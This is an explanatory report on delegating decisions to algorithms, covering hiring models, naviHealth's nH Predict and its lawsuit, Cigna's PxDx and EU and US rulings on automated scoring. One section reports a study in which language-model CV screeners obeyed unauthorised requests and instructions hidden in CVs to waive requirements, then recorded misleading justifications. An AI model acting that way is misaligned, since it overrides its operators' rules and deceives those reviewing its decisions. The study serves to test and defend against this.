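Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, replace the informed superior with an AI. When the AI succeeds, it identifies the best option for the company, while the person prefers a somewhat worse one. The person must put in effort to learn anything, and puts in less if the AI will often decide anyway. They call this falling "asleep at the wheel".

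In an invented example based on the paper's equations, a company has 100 posts to fill, and an empty post is worth nothing. The AI finds the company's favourite applicant for 40 of the posts. When the manager's investigation succeeds, she finds her own favourite, who is worth 80 per cent as much to the company as the company's favourite. The company's favourite is worth a quarter as much to her as her own. Whether the AI succeeds on a post is independent of whether the manager does.

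If the burden of extra effort rises in proportion to the manager's success rate, she succeeds for 60 posts when the AI has the final say (1 − 0.4 = 0.6) and for 90 when she has it (1 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.9). The table shows the company's total, with one point for each best applicant.

| Who has the final say | Posts for which the manager finds someone | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 60 | 68.8 |
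| Manager, if her effort did not change | 60 | 64.0 |
| Manager, with the extra effort | 90 | 76.0 |

When the AI is in charge, its choices are worth 40 points to the company. The manager finds someone for 36 of the other 60 posts, which adds 28.8 points. When the manager is in charge and makes the extra effort, her 90 choices are worth 72 points, and the AI fills 4 of the last 10 posts.

At equal effort, the AI is the better decision-maker, because the final say matters only when both have found someone, and the AI's choice is then worth more. The manager becomes the better choice once having authority makes her succeed on more than 72 posts. If the AI could find the best applicant for 80 posts, it would again be the better choice, with the company getting 83.2 points with the AI in charge and 80 with the manager in charge.

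In the example, with no AI at all, the manager would investigate every post successfully and the company would get 80 points, more than in any row of the table. Athey and colleagues show more generally that an organisation may prefer a less reliable AI if a better one would make people careless. In some conditions it may even prefer a biased AI whose recommendations the manager dislikes, because she will work harder to avoid them. Their model counts only the benefits to the organisation and the employee, so it leaves out the harm to applicants whom the biased AI wrongly rejects.

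The model shows what could happen but not how often. Hoffman and colleagues did not measure how hard recruiters worked, so their results cannot show whether the test made recruiters less careful. The model also leaves out bonuses and other rewards for good results. An employer that can reward someone for making good hires may have less reason to give her the final say just to keep her interested.

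### Four rules for overriding a recommendation

Employers can choose arrangements between leaving every decision to the manager and leaving every decision to the tool.

| Rule | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Free override | Managers can use everything they know | Nobody checks their biases and mistakes |
| Override with written reasons | Others can question the decision | Managers follow the tool to avoid the paperwork |
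| Limited exceptions | Managers must save exceptions for their strongest cases | The limit can be too low to correct a widespread fault |
| Approval by a second person | Someone can stop a bad exception | The second person may know too little, or discourage the manager from investigating |

The 15 companies let managers override the test's recommendations freely. Another risk of this rule is that managers may use a tool only when they like its answer. UNSW Business School's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment in which 242 experienced managers rated a hypothetical employee. About 60 per cent used the algorithm's rating when it was high, but only about 42 per cent when it was low. Their reluctance to use low ratings was associated with worry about damaging their relationship with the employee, not with a belief that the algorithm was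 technically flawed.

Letting managers adjust the final score made no difference to how many used the low rating, but 63 per cent used it when they could change the weight of different kinds of customer feedback. UNSW Business School attributes this to managers feeling that they understood the calculation. Changing the weights also gives each manager some authority over the rule, so two employees with identical feedback could get different scores if their managers chose different weights. Greater use of the tool does not prove that the ratings became more accurate.

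Written reasons help most when someone can check them. "She has five years' experience with our software" is easier to verify than "she seemed a good fit". An employer could also ask for reasons in a random sample of cases where the manager agreed with the tool, so that agreeing is not always the easier choice. None of these hiring studies tests whether written reasons improve decisions.

*Selecting Applicants* (Frankel, 2019) proposes limiting exceptions by average test score rather than by a fixed number. A manager may hire anyone she likes provided that the average score of her hires does not fall below a minimum. Suppose she has four jobs to fill and the minimum average is 70. She can hire someone who scored 45 if the other three scored, say, 75, 78 and 82. Hiring the low scorer narrows her choice for the other three jobs, so she must be confident enough in that applicant to accept the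 restriction.

Another version sets a different acceptance rate for each range of scores. A company might accept nobody with a score below 25, but 10 per cent of those between 25 and 50, 25 per cent of those between 50 and 75, and half of those above 75. In simulations with 12 to 96 applicants, both versions came close to the best possible result, and the version with a minimum average did better. Frankel finds that a company should give more discretion to a well-informed manager and less to a biased one.

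His model assumes that managers learn about applicants without effort, so it leaves out the problem that Aghion and Tirole describe. A limit would also work poorly if the tool made the same mistake repeatedly. If poor transcription gave 40 good applicants scores that were too low, a manager allowed ten exceptions could hire only ten of them. A minimum average score would also make each of them harder to hire, because the wrong scores would pull her average down. Someone with authority over the rule would have to correct the scores or suspend the limit.

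How well approval by a second person works depends on what that person knows. If she sees only the score and a one-line explanation, she will tend to approve everything or refuse everything. If she investigates each applicant herself, the manager has less reason to do so. Aghion and Tirole describe a middle course, in which the subordinate can act without approval and the superior can reverse the decision later, though the reversal involves some loss. The superior will then step in only when the mistake is serious. This could work for a shortlist, which an employer can change before the interviews, but withdrawing a job offer could badly hurt someone who has already resigned from another job.

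A minimum average test score seems a sensible starting point for simple jobs with plenty of data on results, provided someone can suspend it when the scores are wrong. Where managers have important information that the tool lacks, requiring written reasons and checking a sample of decisions would preserve more of that information's value than a minimum score would.

### Changing the balance as evidence accumulates

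An employer does not have to settle the matter permanently. Fish, Sen and Ziani (2025), in *When Should a Principal Delegate to an Agent in Selection Processes?*, study an all-or-nothing choice between reviewing applicants personally and handing the decision to an agent who may have different aims. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, instead proposes adjusting an AI's influence as evidence about its reliability comes in:

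**final recommendation = w × AI's recommendation + (1 − w) × reference recommendation**

The reference score comes from a process that the organisation has already validated, and the weight w, from 0 to 1, sets how much the AI's score counts. If the AI gives an applicant 80, the reference process gives 60 and w is 0.25, the final score is 65. Dixon bases the weight mainly on outside evidence of reliability and the risks of error, not on the AI's stated confidence.

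He compared this approach with five simpler ones in simulations and on historical market data. It did best when the AI was fragile, improving or already good. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that moved quickly towards the reference process did better.

Decisions are harder to evaluate in hiring than in financial markets, where results arrive quickly. An employer may wait months to learn whether a new employee was a good choice, and it seldom finds out how rejected applicants would have done. If a tool wrongly rejects a certain kind of applicant and managers follow its recommendations, the employer will collect no evidence of the mistake.

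Employers would also find it difficult to adjust discretion for individual managers. The recruiters in Hoffman and colleagues' study averaged about 200 hires each after the test arrived. If the standard deviation of employees' lengths of stay is about equal to the mean, chance alone gives each recruiter's average a standard error of about 7 per cent. The 6 per cent difference that the researchers found across hundreds of recruiters would therefore be very hard to detect in one recruiter's record. An employer could use such records to find extreme cases, but not to rank everyone.

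### Applying a requirement and waiving it

A recruiter who overrides a recommendation may be either applying a job requirement or waiving it. Suppose a software job requires experience with SQL, a language for querying databases. A recruiter who decides that an applicant's reporting work involved SQL is applying the requirement. If she accepts that the applicant has never used SQL but shortlists him anyway, she is waiving it. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) argues that an organisation may let a recruiter apply requirements but allow only an administrator to waive them. The exception rates in the 15-company study do not separate the two kinds of override.

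The distinction matters especially when a language model screens CVs, because staff can type requests to it in ordinary words. Roy and colleagues tested four models on CVs for 14 jobs. In some requests, a user asked a model to drop a mandatory requirement and shortlist the applicant, without having the authority to make that change. Without explicit permission rules, the models complied about 65 per cent of the time. Rules on who could change what reduced this to about 6 per cent, and clearly separating users' requests from the system's instructions reduced it to about 1 per cent.

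A system that refused every request would also have scored well on that test, but it would have blocked legitimate exceptions. With both protections, three of the four models followed every authorised request. Roy and colleagues still advise organisations to verify identities and enforce permissions in the surrounding software, rather than rely only on written instructions to the model. Permission rules will not stop an authorised administrator from making a discriminatory exception.

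The record of a decision should show honestly when a requirement was waived. In 93 comparisons, an improper user request or an instruction hidden in a CV reversed the model's decision, and every time the model's justification had a new problem. In one example, a model changed its assessment from "not met" to "met", as if the applicant had gained the missing qualification. A manager reading that record later would not know there was an exception to question. Roy and colleagues recommend recording the evidence, the assessment and any authorised waiver separately.

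The researchers also checked fairness by changing the names on CVs, and found no statistically significant link between caste-associated surnames and scores or shortlisting. A reviewer who looked only at that result could have approved models that usually let unauthorised staff set aside a job requirement when there were no permission rules. The tests used artificial CVs and no actual recruiters, so they do not show how often staff would try this at work.

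## Care decisions at US health insurers

Case managers at naviHealth, a company that manages patients' care for health insurers, reportedly risked dismissal if nursing-home stays differed much from a computer's prediction. The recruiters in the 15-company study, by contrast, could hire against a job test's recommendation without asking anyone. Only doctors, not case managers, had formal authority to end a patient's coverage. Whether the doctors really made those decisions is now at issue in a Minnesota lawsuit.

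### From a prediction to a denial

Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over. More than half of those eligible use Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer a fixed amount per member to provide the cover. The insurer therefore keeps more money when its members use less care. In 2022, a stay in a skilled nursing facility cost traditional Medicare about $14,650 on average, and 30 days of home health visits cost about $1,907, according to *Refusal of Recovery* (U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2024).

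Skilled nursing facilities provide short-term nursing and rehabilitation, often after a stroke or a fall. Medicare Advantage insurers must cover whatever traditional Medicare covers. That includes a stay in such a facility if the patient needs daily skilled care, can in practice get it only as an inpatient there, and meets certain other conditions.

UnitedHealth Group, which owns the insurer UnitedHealthcare, bought naviHealth in 2020. naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with earlier patients in skilled nursing facilities. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) lists the tool's estimates, including the length of stay, the patient's likely recovery, the therapy and help at home she will need, and her risk of returning to hospital. The estimated length of stay forecasts when she will leave, which may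 not be when she stops needing daily skilled care. If some earlier patients left because an insurer stopped paying, the forecast would partly reflect those payment decisions.

According to UnitedHealth Group, two kinds of staff make the formal decisions. Care coordinators, such as nurses or physical therapists, may approve days in a facility but not deny them. Medical directors, who must be licensed physicians, may do either.

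| Stage | Who formally decides | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Nobody | nH Predict estimates the length of stay |
| Review date | Care coordinator | She sets the date, using the estimate as a guide |
| Review | Care coordinator | She approves more days or refers the case |
| Denial | Medical director | A physician applies Medicare's criteria and may end coverage |
| Appeal | Outside reviewers, then judges | They uphold or reverse the denial |

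When coverage is about to end, the facility must give the patient a notice. The patient can ask an outside organisation under contract to Medicare for a fast review, but receives a detailed explanation of the denial only if they appeal. For a refused admission, the insurer first reconsiders its own decision. If it upholds the refusal, the case goes to an independent reviewer hired by Medicare. Later appeals can go to an administrative hearing, the Medicare Appeals Council and finally a federal court.

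UnitedHealth Group says that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions and that medical directors deny care without relying on it. Even if that is true, the tool can affect how long patients stay, because it helps set the review date. If a patient's review falls on day 23 instead of day 16, she has at least another week of covered care before a doctor considers ending it.

### The reported 1 per cent target

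In 2023, Ross and Herman, reporters at the health news outlet STAT, investigated how insurers used algorithms' predictions of how long patients would stay in care. According to STAT's summary of the series, *Denied by AI*, published by the Online Journalism Awards, naviHealth had an overall target of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the days the algorithm projected. Employees reportedly faced dismissal if they did not adhere closely to the predictions. STAT's November 2023 article reported that the company had tightened an earlier target of 3 per cent.

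For a patient with a predicted stay of 16.6 days, 1 per cent is about four hours and 3 per cent is about twelve. An overall target allows more variation in single cases, but not much more. If a coordinator has 20 patients, each predicted to stay 17 days, the predictions total 340 days and a 1 per cent target leaves her 3.4 days to spare. One patient who needs ten extra days would put her over the limit unless others left early.

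A coordinator under that pressure still could not deny care, but could refer a case to a medical director as soon as the predicted date arrived. The doctor might refuse to end coverage. naviHealth had about 122 medical directors and 2,000 coordinators in early 2026, but those numbers do not show how often doctors refused when the prediction was wrong.

STAT's reporting relies heavily on employees' accounts, and the company told STAT that the algorithm was only a guide. The lawsuit repeats the claim about discipline but does not independently confirm it. According to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, the complaint cites STAT for the allegation that workers who did not follow the model lost their jobs, whether or not patients needed more care.

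One patient's record shows how hard it is to tell who made a decision. The patient entered a facility on 3 June 2019, naviHealth projected a stay of 16.6 days, and the patient's lawyer said a denial followed on day 17. A doctor might have followed the projection, or reviewed the file on the expected date and concluded that the patient was ready to leave. The denial came before July 2019, when UnitedHealth Group says it began using naviHealth for these plans, so it may concern a different insurer.

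### What the Senate investigation found

The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained internal records from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which together covered nearly 60 per cent of Medicare Advantage members. The subcommittee's majority staff looked at prior authorisation, in which the insurer must approve care before the patient receives it.

UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7 per cent of requests for care in facilities after a hospital stay in 2019, 10.9 per cent in 2020, 16.3 per cent in 2021 and 22.7 per cent in 2022. For skilled nursing facilities alone, the rate rose from 1.4 per cent in 2019 to 12.6 per cent in 2022. Its denial rate for all kinds of care rose only slightly, from 7.3 to 7.6 per cent.

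These findings do not show that nH Predict caused the denials. They cover patients seeking admission, whereas the reported 1 per cent target concerns how long patients stayed once admitted. However, a UnitedHealthcare presentation from January 2022 described a coordinator completing nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement while the patient was still in hospital. The company told the Senate staff that the document was wrong if it suggested that the tool decided admissions. It later told the court that coordinators had not used nH Predict for any part of prior authorisation since May 2023.

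The timing is also inconclusive. The Senate staff treated 2022 as naviHealth's first full year of managing these requests, but UnitedHealth Group says naviHealth began some of this work in July 2019. If so, naviHealth had been involved for well over a year before the steepest increases, and something else may also have changed.

Software can also increase denials even when a person makes each one. In 2021, UnitedHealthcare tested a model that sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that staff had to review. According to the company's minutes, handling became faster and denials rose, which the company attributed to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. That may be right, but clinicians might also have denied more requests because the system had flagged those requests for review. The higher denial rate is consistent with both explanations.

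An insurer may not need software to deny more requests. Humana turned down a growing share of requests for long-term acute care hospitals, which cost more than any other kind of facility that treats patients after a hospital stay. Its denial rate for them rose by 54 per cent between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions that stressed their high cost. The Senate staff could not establish how far Humana used predictive tools to deny requests.

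### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

Patients and the estates of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth Group and naviHealth in November 2023. They allege that the companies used nH Predict in place of medical professionals, and that families had to pay up to $70,000 for continuing care.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrode them, but he allowed two claims based on the insurance contract to continue. The contract told members that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). The remaining dispute is therefore about who made the decisions. UnitedHealth could have kept this promise even if it denied care that a patient needed, as long as a physician made that decision.

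The plaintiffs have since won access to much of the evidence that could resolve the dispute. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to produce documents on nH Predict's design and purpose, the savings the company expected from buying naviHealth, and the work of its internal AI Review Board. UnitedHealth must also produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors, but it may withhold the tool's source code, data and rules. The court did not decide whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

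No court has yet decided whether the plaintiffs can represent everyone affected. Under the timetable in Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), they have until 31 December 2026 to ask for this, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In August 2026 the two sides were arguing about damages. The plaintiffs contend that members overpaid for insurance because they did not get the human review they had been promised (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). UnitedHealth wants to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits challenges to prices that a company has filed with a regulator.

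### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

The best-known number in the lawsuit is an alleged error rate of 90 per cent. Arnall Golden Gregory's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit* quotes the plaintiffs' claim that UnitedHealth knew of this rate and knew that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders would appeal. The rate comes from appeals that patients won, so it does not cover unchallenged denials.

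If an insurer issues 100,000 denials and patients win 180 of 200 appeals, the reversal rate is 90 per cent. The overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.18 per cent, if the 99,800 unappealed denials were all right, to 99.98 per cent, if they were all wrong. The appeals cannot narrow that range, because patients with strong cases, good records or a determined relative are more likely to appeal.

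A reversal doesn't always mean that the original decision was wrong on the information the insurer had, since a doctor may send better records later. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* also points out that an insurer's quality rating suffers if an independent reviewer disagrees with a denial, so the insurer may prefer to reverse it first. But a low appeal rate doesn't show that patients accept the decisions, because some are too ill to appeal and some die before an appeal could help them.

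To estimate the error rate, independent doctors would have to review a random sample of all denials. The federal health department's inspector general did something similar with requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had denied in 2019. According to the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 13 per cent of the denied requests in that study should have been approved. At that rate, insurers refused nearly 85,000 requests that met Medicare's rules over the whole year, so an error rate far below 90 per cent can still produce many wrongful denials. The study covered many kinds of care and several insurers, so it provides no error rate for nH Predict.

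### Cigna's batches of denials

Nobody disputed that doctors at Cigna, another large insurer, signed the denials. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported in 2023 on a Cigna process called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"). Software compared the test or treatment on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which the company would pay. If the two did not match, the claim went to a medical director, who could reject a batch of such claims without opening the patients' files.

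ProPublica found that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Nobody can read a medical record in that time, so whoever wrote the list of diagnoses that claims had to match effectively made these decisions.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It described PxDx as simple sorting technology for common, low-cost tests that did not use AI and helped to pay doctors faster. It also stressed that the review did not deny anyone care because it took place after treatment. That is an important difference from decisions about a nursing-home stay, though a patient might still receive a bill. Matching codes may be reasonable for catching clerical errors, but it is a poor way to decide whether an unusual patient needed a test.

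The naviHealth dispute would be harder to settle with timestamps, because the company's medical directors could spend 20 minutes on each file and still see mainly patients whose predicted stay had run out. An investigator would also need to know how coordinators chose which cases to refer and when.

### What equal treatment can hide

A review that compares groups of patients could miss a serious fault in a length-of-stay prediction if the fault affects each group equally. Suppose nH Predict predicts a 17-day stay for 100 patients in each of two groups, and the insurer stops paying for all of them on day 17. The groups have the same average stay and the same denial rate. If 30 patients in each group still need daily skilled care, the groups also have the same rate of wrongful denials, although 60 people have lost care they were entitled to.

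The groups' needs might also differ. For example, 20 patients in one group and 40 in the other might still need care on day 17, because more patients in the second group have dementia and recover slowly. The insurer would still pay for the same number of days in each group. To find the disparity, reviewers would have to establish medical need from the patients' files instead of comparing paid days.

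Neither comparison includes patients who never enter a facility. STAT also reported that UnitedHealth used secret rules that kept some people, including some with cognitive impairments, from getting rehabilitation at all. A review limited to the length of nursing-home stays would leave them out. The Senate's figures do not make up for this omission, because they compare insurers and types of care, not groups of patients.

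### The federal rule on individual assessment

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, tightened its rules in 2023, effective January 2024. The rules require insurers to judge medical necessity from the patient's history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. Insurers may refuse care in a particular facility only if the patient does not meet traditional Medicare's criteria for that setting. A physician or another health professional with suitable expertise must review any denial based on medical necessity.

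In February 2024, CMS explained that under this rule an insurer may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will stay, but may not end her coverage based on the prediction alone. UnitedHealth describes a process much like this, so the rule does not force the company to give up such a tool. Whether it violated the rule would depend on what happened in practice, such as whether anyone reassessed the patient before coverage ended.

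CMS can audit and fine insurers, but it has lacked some of the data it needs to decide what to audit. Insurers reported denials for all care combined, and UnitedHealthcare's combined denial rate rose by only 0.3 percentage points while its rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled. The Senate staff recommended that CMS collect figures for each type of service, audit insurers whose denials rise sharply, and stop predictive tools from unduly influencing reviewers. *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, describes how the two senators later demanded records from the three insurers after further inspector general reports.

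In late 2024, CMS also proposed requiring insurers that use AI to ensure equitable access to services, but it left the proposal out of the final rule it issued in April 2025. This did not affect the requirement for individual assessment, which was already in force.

### California's SB 1120

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect on 1 January 2025. It bars health insurers from letting AI or other software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make that decision, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. This requirement applies regardless of how heavily the insurer relied on the tool, unlike the state's later corroboration duty for employers.

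The law also bars insurers from reviewing care with software that bases its conclusions solely on data about groups of patients. Insurers must apply any review software fairly and without discrimination, review its performance periodically and let regulators inspect it. The law does not specify how to measure fairness, so a regulator would have to choose between comparing denial rates and checking which patients still needed care.

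Two state agencies, the Department of Managed Health Care and the Department of Insurance, enforce these rules and can penalise insurers. A doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on each denial could hardly claim to have considered each patient's history. But the law sets no minimum review time, and a doctor who opens every file may still feel pressure to agree with a prediction.

SB 1120 probably would not have helped the patients in the Minnesota case even if they had all lived in California after it took effect. Federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans, apart from rules on licensing and solvency. A Californian in one of these plans who loses coverage on the predicted day must therefore rely mainly on the federal rule and her right to appeal. Many large employers pay their workers' medical claims directly, and federal law largely exempts those plans from state insurance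 rules too.

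## Scores bought from outside suppliers: SCHUFA and Workday

naviHealth belonged to the same group as the insurer whose members it assessed. Many organisations instead buy scores from an unrelated company. The supplier knows how it calculated a score but does not make the final decision, while the buyer makes the final decision without knowing how the supplier calculated the score. Someone who is refused a loan or a job may then find that neither company can, or will, explain why.

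European judges had to decide whether a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, could itself be an automated decision. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an American court is considering whether a software supplier can be liable for discrimination in other companies' hiring.

### When a credit score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with her, authorised by law, or based on her explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

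SCHUFA gives banks and other clients scores that estimate, for example, how likely a person is to repay a loan. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on these scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023). The case concerns a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her access to her data and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner in Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU how to interpret Article 22.

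SCHUFA plainly calculated its scores automatically, so the argument was about whether a score was a "decision" with a significant effect. The CJEU gave the word a broad meaning that could include the result of a credit calculation. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The CJEU therefore held that producing the score is itself an automated decision where the client "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract.

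The judges wanted to close a gap in protection. If the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of an automated decision, because it would not have made one. The bank might have to explain its refusal, but it would generally lack the information to do so.

According to Verfassungsblog (2023), it is less clear that a score is a decision, and the CJEU relied heavily on the Wiesbaden court's description of lending practice. The objection has some force because SCHUFA's legal position now depends on what other companies do. If one bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with a low score and another refuses 55, SCHUFA does the same work for both but is probably making automated decisions only about the first bank's applicants.

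The first bank's 97 refusals, like a low override rate, do not show whether its staff read the files, so a court might also need evidence of how the staff worked. The CJEU's approach is still harder to evade than New York City's threshold for hiring tools, which depends partly on the weight an employer says it gives a score.

### What the ruling left to the German court

The CJEU left the legality of SCHUFA's scoring to the Wiesbaden court, which had to decide whether section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act authorised it. That court had serious doubts, because the section regulates the use of a score but not its creation. SCHUFA would be in breach of Article 22 without a valid legal basis, and even if the court found one, it would still have to check the safeguards and compliance with the GDPR's general rules.

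MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* says the national court also had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in the refusal. But the CJEU's press release *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023) notes that the Wiesbaden court had already said the score played that role.

Under the judgment, a national law that authorises automated decisions must also provide safeguards, including sound statistical methods and measures to prevent discriminatory effects. The GDPR passage the judges relied on lists ethnic origin, religion, health and several other characteristics, but not sex or age. Article 22's limits on sensitive data also omit sex and age, so a score that marked down older borrowers could satisfy those limits and still break equality law. The judgment does not require an agency to compare refusal rates between groups.

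### What an explanation must contain

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-information company, had used an automated assessment to rate her as insufficiently creditworthy. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) describes her attempts to find out why. The company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the company had already done enough.

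The information she received also appeared to be wrong, because it showed that she had very good credit although the actual assessment had led to the refusal. The Vienna court handling enforcement therefore asked how much the company had to reveal and how anyone could check that information.

In February 2025, the CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation is not enough, because the person must understand the result well enough to challenge it. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release on the case, says it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the outcome. For example, a company might tell a customer that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one.

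If a company believes that a full explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. German courts have still differed over whether a credit agency must disclose how much each factor counted.

An explanation can help one customer find an error, such as a debt that belongs to someone with the same name. It is much less useful for detecting discrimination, because the customer cannot see how the company scored everyone else. In the Vienna case, a court-appointed expert proposed giving the customer a list of other scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check whether the company had told her the truth. A regulator could also use such a list to compare groups, if the list included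 the relevant characteristics.

### How a Dutch court examined Uber's reviewers

Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company can avoid it by involving a person. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered how much involvement is enough in three judgments of 4 April 2023 on the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Drivers had asked how software matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated the probability that they were committing fraud.

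The court granted most of the requests but limited the right to an explanation to decisions that were solely automated (Metikoš, 2023, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*). European data protection authorities had already advised that human involvement must be more than symbolic and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. These conditions resemble part of an authority test, but they do not require evidence that reviewers catch the tool's mistakes.

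Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases of drivers whose accounts it deactivated for suspected fraud. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal was not persuaded, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications the reviewers had or that they had spoken to the drivers. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court found the reviews merely symbolic.

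WageIndicator's *April 2023* conflicts with Eurofound's account of an Uber judgment. It reports that all the deactivations involved meaningful human intervention and that some followed a conversation with Uber's risk team. Later events support Eurofound's account, at least for some drivers. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, published by the drivers' union ADCU, reports that a lower court found Uber had not obeyed the appeal court's order to explain the automated dismissal of two drivers. The appeal court would not have made that order if it had thought that people made those decisions. The penalty was to grow by €4,000 for each further day that Uber did not comply.

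The appeal court expected companies to disclose the factors they had considered and, in general terms, how much each counted. It accepted that Uber and Ola had trade secrets but not that these justified withholding everything. Metikoš welcomes this disclosure but criticises limiting it to solely automated decisions, because a driver may need an explanation just as much when a person decides with an algorithm's help. Austria's data protection authority had granted such a request in 2020.

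The SCHUFA judgment, eight months later, partly answers this criticism. If a buyer draws strongly on a supplier's score, the supplier may owe an explanation even though a person at the buyer signs the refusal. It is less clear how far this reasoning applies to a company that calculates its own scores, because the CJEU was addressing a gap between two companies. Uber faces further litigation over Article 22. Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* sets out a foundation's claim, not yet upheld by any court, that Uber unlawfully automates drivers' pay and the allocation of rides.

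### Proposed EU changes and the UK's test

In its "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital laws, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22. The new wording would have presented automated decisions as permitted under certain conditions, and would have let companies use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that this moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

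Member states then appeared to back away from changing Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, revised the Commission's proposal for governments to discuss. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that a draft compromise removed the proposed changes to the article. The draft was only a negotiating text, and Article 22 keeps its existing wording unless the Council and the European Parliament agree to change it. A separate amending law postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules.

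The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22. Under the Act, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. A lender whose staff glance at a score and click "refuse" would have difficulty showing that their involvement was meaningful.

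The UK test matters more for what a company must do for the person after a decision than for whether it may automate the decision. The Act generally permits significant automated decisions, but sets stricter conditions for those that rely on sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. The company must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but are not bound by it, so they could reach a different view of when a supplier's score is a decision.

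### Mobley's claim against Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to manage job applications. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, according to Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and was rejected every time. In February 2023 he sued Workday, alleging that its recommendations discriminated by race, age and disability.

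Mobley argues that employers made Workday their agent by delegating screening to it. *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (Law and the Workplace, 2025) notes that he does not allege that Workday was his prospective employer. The agency argument matters because federal discrimination laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents.

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to proceed with his claim that Workday acted as an agent of employers. She reasoned that rejecting applicants and choosing whom to interview are traditionally employers' functions, and that he had plausibly alleged that Workday performed them. One rejection had arrived at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had read his application. She distinguished the software he described from a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants by its own criteria.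 But she dismissed his alternative claim that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not shown that it found workers for employers.

Like the judges in the SCHUFA case, Lin worried about a gap in protection. If a supplier built a discriminatory tool and the employer did not know it was discriminatory, applicants might be unable to hold either company responsible for intentional discrimination. Agency liability would let applicants bring a claim against the supplier without necessarily excusing the employer.

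At that stage of a case, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. Lin therefore did not find that Workday was an agent, only that it would be one if Mobley could prove what he alleged. Later rulings have been similarly limited:

| Ruling | What it allowed | What it did not decide |
|---|---|---|
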